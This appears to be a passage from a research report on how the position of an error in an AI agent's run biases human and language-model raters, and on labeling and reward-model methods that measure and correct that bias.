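The main problem with applying these theories to agent runs is that the steps depend on one another. The proof that order should not matter assumes independent items. In a run, an early mistake affects what the agent does next, and a late step may show whether the agent repaired it.

Suppose an agent has a 3% chance at each step of a 50-step trajectory of repairing an outstanding error. An error at step 5 survives the remaining 45 steps with a probability of 0.97⁴⁵, or 25%, while an error at step 45 survives the remaining 5 with a probability of 0.97⁵, or 86%. A rater who cannot tell whether the agent repaired either error should penalize the late one about 3.4 times as heavily.

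These weights have exactly the same exponential shape as a leak of 3% per step, so position weights alone don't show whether a rater is forgetting early evidence or reasoning correctly about repairs. If the rater can see that neither error was repaired, as in the two matched runs, a rater who reasons about repairs has no reason to give the end more weight, but one who forgets early evidence would still do so.

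People seem to forgive errors that a machine corrects. In an online experiment, *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm trying to put a bottle in the trash. Before and after each video, people bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and stated their confidence, which together gave a score from −5 to 5. The score fell by 3.40 points when the robot pushed the bottle instead of grasping it. When the robot made the same mistake but succeeded later in the video, the score rose by 0.23, compared with 1.31 when it succeeded at once.

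Violette and colleagues found no evidence of a difference between successes with and without a preceding failure. But with only about 30 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a small penalty for the initial failure. It also had no videos in which success came before failure, so it does not show how much of the forgiveness was due to the order.

A late correction can mislead a rater too. In one LongRCA run, an agent planned a three-day trip with a budget of $1,200. At steps 73 to 77, it recorded nightly accommodation prices as totals for two nights. It later corrected a separate arithmetic mistake in the food budget but left the lodging at $317 instead of $634. With flights at $596, the flights and lodging alone cost $1,230, which was over budget. A rater who relied on the last part of the run would see checks, a correction and an approved budget, and could easily conclude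 that the plan was sound.

The median LongRCA run continued for 48 steps after its root error, and 28% of runs continued for more than 100. Early errors can do more damage than late ones, because the agent may build all its later work on them. The correct position weights therefore depend on the task, and in some runs they should favor the beginning.

Raters whose preferences are used to train agents have another reason to give the end extra weight. They often see only a segment of a run, and the segment's last state indicates what is likely to happen next. If two segments have earned the same rewards but one ends closer to the goal, it is reasonable to prefer that one. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) represents such preferences by adding the value of the final state to the rewards along the way.

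Human choices support the idea that people give extra weight to the final state. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the change in value between the start and end of a segment influenced people's preferences independently of the rewards in between. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), this change remained correlated with people's preferences whichever question the researchers asked. This extra weight differs from recency because it applies to the situation at the end, not to every late action.

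### How position weights enter a reward model

When a reward model learns from comparisons, a common assumption is that raters' choices follow a logistic curve:

probability of preferring run A = 1 / [1 + exp(value of B − value of A)]

According to *SP3O* (2026), most existing methods treat a segment's value as the plain sum of the rewards at its steps. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points out that this assumes people assess each step separately and add up the results accurately, with equal weights. The same paper warns that anchoring and the peak-end rule could make this assumption false.

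To see what happens when it is false, suppose the error in each of the two 50-step runs should lower the rating by 2. The rater gives the last step a weight of 1 and each earlier step 5% less weight than the step after it, so step k has a weight of 0.95⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

| | Error at step 5 | Error at step 45 |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 2 | 2 |
| Position weight | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Cost in the rater's judgment | 0.20 | 1.55 |

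The rater judges the early-error run better by 1.35, and so prefers it with probability 1/[1 + exp(−1.35)], or about 79%. The probability would be 50% with equal weights, and 65% if the weights fell by only 1% per step.

A reward model that assumes equal weights cannot represent an error's position, so it must attribute the 79% to some other difference between the runs. Suppose that all the early errors in the training data are misread instructions and all the late ones are faulty final edits. With enough comparisons, including some with error-free runs, the reward model would estimate a penalty of 0.20 for a misread instruction and 1.55 for a faulty edit. An agent trained on these estimates would score better by misreading seven instructions than by making one faulty edit, although the two kinds of error are equally bad.

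Collecting more labels from the same raters would not correct this. The reward model would only estimate the wrong severities more precisely. If each kind of error were equally common at every position, the reward model would not confuse one kind with another, but it would still underestimate the severity of errors in general, because most would have a weight well below 1.

A reward model that reads the whole run and gives it a single score can weight early and late steps differently, so it could learn that late errors lower raters' scores more than early ones. It would then predict the raters better but also reproduce their order effect, and training an agent on it would do little to discourage early mistakes.

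### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether raters judge the same error differently when it comes early in an AI agent's run than when it comes late. Such a test is harder than reversing a list of traits, because shuffling the steps of a run usually makes it incoherent. Researchers would have to insert the same error at different points and let the run continue plausibly. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Who&When Pro collection contains more than 12,000 runs with deliberately inserted errors, but these runs average only 7.5 steps.

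In the closest experiment, *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people the same six videos of a robot arm delivering furniture parts. Two deliveries succeeded, two partly succeeded and two failed. The order varied, so the failures came first, in the middle or last. People rated the robot's competence in each video right after watching it, then rated the robot overall after all six videos and a short memory game.

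| Position of the failures | Average of the six video ratings | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.18 |

On the seven-point scale, late failures lowered the final rating by well over a point, while the averages of the six video ratings did not differ significantly. This result shows clear recency and no sign of primacy. After each video, participants rated only that video, not the robot overall, so the experiment does not test the belief-adjustment model's prediction for step-by-step responding.

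The videos also showed six separate deliveries, so a failed delivery did not affect the next one and a later success did not repair an earlier failure. This weakened the usual reason for giving the end more weight, but someone who thought the robot was breaking down could still have reasonably given it a low final rating. Six short videos are also much easier to remember than 150 steps of an agent's work.

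Other studies, which do not isolate order, suggest that overall ratings are not simple averages. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated whole image sequences lower than the average of their ratings for the individual images. A few bad images apparently outweighed many good ones, wherever they occurred in the sequence. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the last turn of a conversation affected the overall impression more than earlier turns did. This weighting may be reasonable, since users leave with the last suggestion.

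A rating made after the run can also miss an early failure. Steinfeld, Yanco and their coauthors (2013) measured people's trust in a robot while it was working. Early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but the usual questionnaire after the run did not show this loss.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports a pattern that resembles the belief-adjustment model's contrast effect, in which negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. A robot's failure reduced trust more when it followed a mild failure than when it followed a severe one. However, this result concerns trust after the second failure and does not establish that reversing the order of the same two failures changes the final judgment.

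### Order effects from one run to the next

Raters usually judge many runs, so their opinion of one can affect how they judge another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, reported a similar carryover between tasks in the AI-advice experiment that they reanalyzed in *The Belief Update Gate*. The AI system's accuracy differed between tasks, but if people's belief in its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, that belief was still 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

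A rater who has just seen an agent fail may therefore start its next run with a lower anchor. This would be reasonable for predicting how the run will end, but it would be a mistake if it lowered the score of a run that turned out well. Experience may not protect raters from this carryover. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), first impressions of an AI system affected later trust only among people who knew the subject. Those experts who saw the system's errors first started with little trust and gained hardly any as it improved.

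Raters can also change over a working day or a longer project. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit preference data for changes in what they call rater state, which includes mood and attention. They worry that stressful work, such as reading distressing material, may gradually change which answers raters prefer.

Random errors by different raters tend to cancel out over many labels, but shifts in the same direction do not. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, stress affects 20% of the labels and raises the probability of choosing one kind of answer by 15 percentage points. If raters would otherwise choose that kind of answer 50% of the time, the rate across all labels rises to 53%. A reward model that fits this rate exactly gives that kind of answer an extra reward of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

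Training can then amplify the difference. Developers usually penalize an agent or chatbot for moving too far from its original behavior, and the weaker this penalty, the more a small reward difference changes what it does. In the idealized case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyze, an extra reward of 0.12 with a penalty strength of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the favored answer by exp(1.2), or about 3.3.

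The paper's proposed audit would test whether raters' preferences drift within a session or over calendar time, after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the AI model, and whether any drift follows their exposure to distressing material. This requires records of who gave each label and when, which developers rarely publish. The paper proposes a way to detect drift but provides no evidence of order effects within a run, because it contains no data from raters and its predictions concern emotionally supportive answers.

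There is some evidence that labeling habits drift in simpler work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, mainly because of two of the three annotators. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. This pattern is consistent with inattentive labeling, but it is hard to tell from three people how general it is.

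Webster and colleagues' students showed stronger primacy after a long exam. If raters of agent runs tire in the same way, a rater might give more weight to the end of a run in the morning and to its beginning in the evening. A reward model trained on the combined labels would learn an average of the two patterns, which might not describe the rater at either time.

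## Labeling methods that reduce order effects

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a labeling method reduces order effects in agent runs. The evidence for each method comes from experiments with other material or from agreement between raters, which can also result from a shared bias. Some methods give early steps more influence, which helps if raters show recency but makes primacy worse. A project therefore needs to know whether its own raters show recency or primacy.

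### Step labels combined by a fixed formula

A project can ask raters to label every step and then add up the labels with a formula, instead of asking for one overall score. The formula sets how much each step counts, so raters cannot give the last few steps extra weight when forming an overall judgment. The robot experiment by Luebbers and colleagues suggests that this could help, since late failures lowered the final ratings much more than they lowered the average of the ratings given after each video.

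In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), raters marked each of the 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (incorrect or harmful). Two raters labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

Order can still affect the individual labels. If raters judge the whole run so far at each step, their labels will usually show recency. Asking only about the current step should reduce this, although rating one step can sharpen its contrast with the next. A scale with three options leaves less room for this contrast effect than a scale from 0 to 100.

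The formula can also introduce its own bias. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, raters mark an error as −1, along with every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If an error at step 5 of a 50-step run affects everything after it, the labels add up to 4 − 46 = −42. If the error comes at step 45 instead, they add up to 44 − 6 = +38. The gap is reasonable if the early error spoils more work. But if both errors do the same damage, the early one lowers the sum far too much, however careful the raters are. Counting each error once, at the step where it began, avoids the problem.

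Agents often repair their errors, which also complicates the formula. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors. Only one error per run caused the failure, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others, so subtracting a point for every error would mostly penalize mistakes that the agents fixed. Raters could record whether each error was repaired, but this is hard to judge. The annotators agreed less on what became of an error (kappa = 0.38) than on whether a step contained one (kappa = 0.54).

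The main drawback is the labor required. The average LongRCA run would need about 18 times as many labels as the average run in *AgentProcessBench*. Averaging the labels instead of adding them can also favor agents that give up early. In Fan and colleagues' data, the agent with the lowest success rate had a relatively high share of correct steps because it stopped early on difficult tasks.

### Criteria that raters see before the run

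A project can define in advance what counts as an error, how serious each kind is, and how to treat repairs. Clear criteria should mainly reduce the primacy effects that arise when early evidence changes how labelers interpret later evidence, since people are most likely to misread ambiguous evidence in favor of what they already think.

The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* worked from a written guideline and practiced on separate runs first. They had to choose the earliest step that contained an explicit mistake responsible for the failure. In the 50-run study, the researchers also rejected vague reasons such as "the agent seems off-track". Agreement was high on customer-service runs, but every annotator had the guideline, so its effect on agreement is unknown.

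Writing criteria and training raters takes time. Zhang and colleagues used 100 runs for practice before the main LongRCA annotation. Criteria alone are unlikely to remove recency, because it persisted when Tubbs and colleagues trained people to understand the task and assess the evidence. A criterion can also favor one end of the run. "Choose the earliest decisive error" is a sensible rule for finding the cause of a failure, but a score based only on that error would ignore later ones.

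### Advance notice of a justification

A labeling team can tell raters, before they open a run, that they will have to explain their label to someone whose views they do not know. Tetlock found that accountability prevented primacy only when people knew about it before reading the evidence. Among professionals, accountability has improved recall more reliably than it has removed order effects.

The justification must not take more work for one answer than for another. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from ten tables in company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This half marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with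 66% for the other half.

If raters must explain only the errors they report, "no error" becomes the quick answer. A project can avoid this by asking for an explanation of similar length for either answer. It should ask for explanations only at the end of the run, because a rater who defends an opinion halfway through may become committed to it. Money may not be a good substitute for accountability, since offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% did not improve accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

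### Shorter sessions with breaks

Tired students showed stronger primacy in the experiment by Webster and colleagues, so shorter sessions might reduce this effect. A two-hour session covers only three or four LongRCA runs at 30 to 40 minutes each. Presenting runs in random order would also keep tiredness from affecting one type of run more than another.

Breaks between runs are safer than breaks within them. A planning task halfway through the clips turned primacy into recency among the frisbee players in Smith's study, and stopping mid-run to answer messages might affect a rater the same way.

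Working speed is a poor guide to whether raters are tired. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, but time was almost unrelated to accuracy. Everyone also saw the same three tables first, so those tables may have taken longer to read. Repeating a few runs at different times of day would be a better test of fatigue.

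### Neutral summaries and AI suggestions

Raters who cannot easily find an early step again may rely on memory, and right after reading a run, people remember its end better than its beginning. Summaries can help raters find earlier steps. The LongRCA annotators used factual summaries for this purpose but had to support their labels with the original record.

Raters still often disagreed about the step, and no group worked without summaries, so the effect of the summaries is unknown. A summary can also leave out an error that looks like a routine step, so raters should use it only for navigation.

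An AI suggestion about where the error is could save more time, but it gives raters an anchor before they have read anything. Three models suggested error locations to the *TRAJDEBUG* annotators, who could also see why each run had failed. The table shows how often each model's suggestion matched the final human label.

| Model | 400 customer-service runs | 86 coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 48.8% |
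| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 55.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most matches on customer-service runs and the fewest on coding runs, so the annotators did not simply follow one model. But these figures cannot measure anchoring, because every annotator saw the suggestions. A 77% match could mean that the model and the annotators found the same errors independently, or that the annotators would have matched the model 60% of the time on their own and its suggestions persuaded them in the remaining matches.

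The same problem affects *AgentProcessBench*, where annotators saw labels from three models and their final labels matched each model's 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. Fan and colleagues take the remaining disagreement as a sign of independent judgment, but annotators can reject a third of the suggestions and still be swayed by some of the rest. Hiding the suggestions from a random half of the annotators and comparing the two groups' labels would measure the influence directly.

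Beck and colleagues tested whether the first AI suggestions people see affect how much they trust later ones. For the first three tables, half the participants saw only correct AI figures and the other half saw only wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how well they judged the other seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. General attitudes toward AI mattered more, since skeptical participants caught more errors. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* found that first impressions affected only experts, which is consistent with this result because Beck and colleagues recruited members of the public.

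The experiment examined trust from one table to the next, so it does not show how an error's position within a run affects a label. People caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for a valid figure. This suggests that AI suggestions are most dangerous when they contain the second kind of error. Many agent errors, such as treating a nightly price as a total, are closer to that kind.

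### A second look at early steps

A project can require raters to reread the first part of a run before they give a label. This should counteract forgetting and requires little extra reading. Rereading the first 20 steps of a 156-step run adds about 13% to the number of steps read.

The closest evidence comes from people choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text and had 300 people reveal it with the mouse, to record what they read. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. Participants returned to a part they had already left in 54% of trials, and those who agreed with each other did so more often.

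This is only a correlation, because nobody was randomly assigned to reread. Careful people may both reread more and judge more consistently. Some pairs may also be easier, leaving people time to check an answer they are already sure of. People reread the reply they went on to choose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in only 25%, which suggests that they were often confirming a decision. Other kinds of extra reading went with disagreement, as people who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the replies, and they read more slowly.

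Rereading can also overcorrect. In the number experiments by Mason and colleagues, recalling some numbers just before a judgment seemed to give those numbers extra influence, and rereading early steps could likewise give those steps extra influence. Rereading early steps would be the wrong remedy for raters who already neglect the end. De Langis and colleagues found that people skipped more words toward the end of a reply, even though replies averaged only about 136 words. Until a project's organizers know which part raters neglect, they could ask raters to reread a randomly chosen part.

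### Different starting points for different raters

If several people rate each run, they can read its parts in different orders. Suppose each run is split into thirds, and raters give a weight of 0.2 to the third they read first, 0.3 to the one they read second and 0.5 to the one they read last. The table shows the result when three raters each start at a different third and continue from the beginning after reaching the end.

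| Where the rater starts | Weight of steps 1–50 | Weight of steps 51–100 | Weight of steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Step 51 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Step 101 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The average rating has no order bias, even though each rater is still biased. This holds for any set of weights, whether they produce primacy, recency or a U shape, as long as the weights depend only on reading order.

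That condition is unlikely to hold exactly. Someone who starts at step 101 may not understand what the agent is doing, and so may give the end less weight. A short neutral summary of the earlier steps would help. The method also triples the cost if the project would otherwise use one rater per run. It increases disagreement between raters too, which the project should not mistake for carelessness.

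Comparing two complete runs is simpler, because half the raters can read run A first and half can read run B first. This balances the order of the runs but doesn't reduce order effects within each run.

### Handing the reading to a language model

Language models are also sensitive to order, although they don't get tired and can read a run several times at little cost. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to choose one summary, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also reports that this inconsistency varies widely between models and datasets.

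In *Tampered ML* (2026), models tried to tell original machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw. When the more capable models chose correctly in only one of the two orders, their explanations for the correct choice identified the flaw more than 86% of the time. These reversals are therefore not all guesses, since the models could recognize the flaw but the order affected whether they did. Running every comparison in both orders and flagging the reversals is a minimum precaution.

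The score for a single run may depend on where evidence appears in the text. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports strong primacy in small models that answer questions about images. In one test, the models were right 45.2% of the time when the key evidence came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last.

Larger models did much better on scientific evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models ten experimental results and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true. One result strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral. In 768 cases, the strong result came first, fourth, seventh or tenth. The researchers also trained versions of the open model Qwen3 to give better-calibrated probabilities, and called them Ibis0.

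The next table converts their results into percentage points for a belief near 50%. A positive number indicates primacy, meaning the strong result raised the model's belief more when it came first than later.

| Model | Extra effect of coming first |
|---|---|
| Ibis0, giving a probability without writing any text | +5.8 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | +4.0 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | +1.2 |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | +1.0 |
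| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −1.6 |
| Ibis0 with reasoning | −1.6 |

Models showed about 3 points less primacy when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, both before and after the extra training. The evidence is stronger for Ibis0, because the estimate for Qwen3 was only just distinguishable from zero. Reasoning can also overcorrect, since it gave Ibis0 a slight preference for later evidence. Of the three Ibis0 versions, the one with the most accurate forecasts had the largest order effect, so accuracy tests alone would not reveal the problem.

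A model's earlier judgments can also influence its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models a series of yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments or meals in a single conversation. When most of the earlier answers were the same, the next answer shifted by about five percentage points on average, usually toward the earlier ones. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. Starting a new conversation for each item removes this influence completely, which is impossible with human raters.

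A model's labels can still be wrong after order effects are removed. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models find the decisive error in runs from the LongRCA benchmark. Their best method found the exact step 24.1% of the time on the full benchmark, and 31.5% of the time on a 200-run subset with a stronger model, Kimi K3. Newer models may do better, but a project still needs people to check some of the labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model's error rate on one agent's runs may not apply to another's, and recommends auditing a random sample of the runs being scored.

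### A matched-run check

Any labeling project can measure its own order effect with pairs of runs that contain the same error at different points. The check works for human raters and for models:

1. Take a successful run and insert the same error early in one copy and late in another. Let the agent continue from each error, and keep only pairs in which it never repairs the error and the damage is the same.
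2. Keep the original run without the error as a third version.
3. Assign raters to versions at random, so that each rater sees only one version of a run, and mix these runs with ordinary work.
4. Ask raters to approve or reject the run, and only then to list the errors they noticed.

The list of errors helps explain any difference. If raters notice early errors less often than late ones, the problem is attention or memory. If they notice both equally often but penalize one more, the problem is how they weigh them.

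The project then fits a regression:

log odds of approval = run + rater + a × (error present) + b × (error present × position)

The "run" and "rater" terms account for differences in run quality and rater strictness. Position goes from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. A negative b means late errors reduce approval more than early ones (recency), and a positive b means the reverse (primacy).

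How many ratings does this take? Suppose raters approve 60% of the runs with an early error and 50% of those with a late one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of ratings needed per version is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so a project should plan for about 390 per version. Detecting a 20-point difference would take about 90 per version, and detecting a 5-point difference would take almost 1,600.

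Ratings by the same person, or of the same run, tend to be similar, so each adds less information than an independent one. Beck and colleagues allowed for this by increasing their sample by 25%, which here would raise the number of ratings per version from 390 to about 490. At 35 minutes per rating, the early and late versions alone would take about 570 hours. Recording scores on a fine scale instead of approvals would reduce the number of ratings per version, before the 25% increase, from 390 to about 245, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that raters approve a run whenever their underlying score passes a cutoff.

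Testing evidence only in first and last place can show whether it has more effect at one end, but can't detect a U shape, where it has more effect at both ends than in the middle. Igoe and colleagues ran into this problem with Ibis0 without reasoning. Evidence had about the same extra effect in first and last place, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no order effect. Adding one or two positions in the middle would reveal the U shape.

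The same design can test whether a labeling method brings b closer to zero, with half the raters using the method and half not. Detecting a change in the order effect takes about four times as many ratings as detecting an order effect of the same size, so most projects could test only one or two methods this way.

### Using position weights to fit a reward model

A project can account for any remaining order effect when it trains a reward model. Suppose raters approve 80% of runs without an error, 60% of runs with an error at step 5, and 50% of runs with the same error at step 45. The early error lowers the log odds of approval by 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 and the late one lowers them by 1.39, so the early error has about 71% of the late one's influence.

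The exponential weighting function in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* can turn this ratio into a weight for every step. In a run of n steps, step k has a weight of:

wₖ = exp[−β(n − k)]

A β of zero means equal weights, a positive β means recency and a negative β means primacy. The two errors are 40 steps apart, so β = −ln(0.71)/40, or about 0.009. Each step has roughly 0.9% less weight than the one after it.

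The project then puts these weights into the equation that links rewards to raters' choices:

probability of preferring run A = 1 / [1 + exp(Σ wₖrₖ for run B − Σ wₖrₖ for run A)]

Here rₖ is the reward model's value for step k. During fitting, the weights account for the raters' order effect, so the reward model can fit the ratings without undervaluing events that tend to happen early. When the project later uses the reward model to train an agent, it drops the weights and counts each step's reward equally.

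In the earlier example of two 50-step runs, dividing the apparent severities of 0.20 and 1.55 by their position weights of 0.10 and 0.77 gives the true severity of 2 for both errors, so the reward model would learn that they are equally bad.

The correction is only as accurate as the weights. With 390 ratings per version, the 95% confidence interval for β in the example runs from about 0.002 to 0.015. An average weight can also be wrong for every rater, for example if a minority have a large order effect and the rest have none. With enough ratings per person, the project could estimate separate weights for different raters.

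The correction also cannot recover information that raters ignored. With weights of 0.10 for early errors and 0.77 for late ones, it would take about 60 times as many comparisons to estimate the harm from early errors as precisely as the harm from late ones. It is therefore better to reduce a strong order effect during labeling and use the weights only to correct what remains.

The project should also correct only the mistaken part of the weighting. Raters may have good reason to care about the state in which a run ends, or to assume that an agent has repaired an early error. The matched runs help separate the mistake from these reasons, because the agent never repairs the error and the final damage is the same. The project should keep some matched runs out of the training data for a final test. A reward model free of order effects should give the early-error and late-error versions nearly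 the same score.
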